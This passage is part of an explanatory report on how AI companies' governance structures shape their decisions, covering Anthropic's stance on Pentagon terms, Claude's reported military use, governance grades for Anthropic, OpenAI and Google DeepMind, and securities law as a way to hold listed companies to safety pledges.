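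Anthropic's structure may not explain its decision. OpenAI, which a charity controls, accepted the Pentagon's terms just as Google did, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's trustees had anything to do with Anthropic's choice. The views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may explain it just as well. Strover also warns against treating the company as a hero, since the Defense Department already used Claude widely. When Amodei was asked about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it, according to the Future of Life Institute. He maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's limits, because a person had made the final decision. Like Google, Anthropic may struggle to enforce limits on work it can't see.

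The institute's governance grades do not help settle the question, because the experts were partly grading the structures themselves. They gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. A structure may also affect decisions without the public knowing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally asked for two models to be delayed, and the public learned of this only because the committee's chair had to testify in court. Managers may also drop a risky plan because they expect directors to reject it. A comparison based on public conflicts will miss such cases and make the structures look weaker than they are.

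Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the companies' incentives to put their missions first, but she also sees new ways to hold them to their promises, including securities law. American companies may not mislead investors about anything important to the value of their shares. If Anthropic told its shareholders that it tested every model before release, and the share price fell when they learned that it had not, they could sue. Breaking the companies' earlier pledges carried no penalty. However, the damages would go to the shareholders, not to people harmed by the untested model, and the company could reduce the risk of being sued by promising its investors less.
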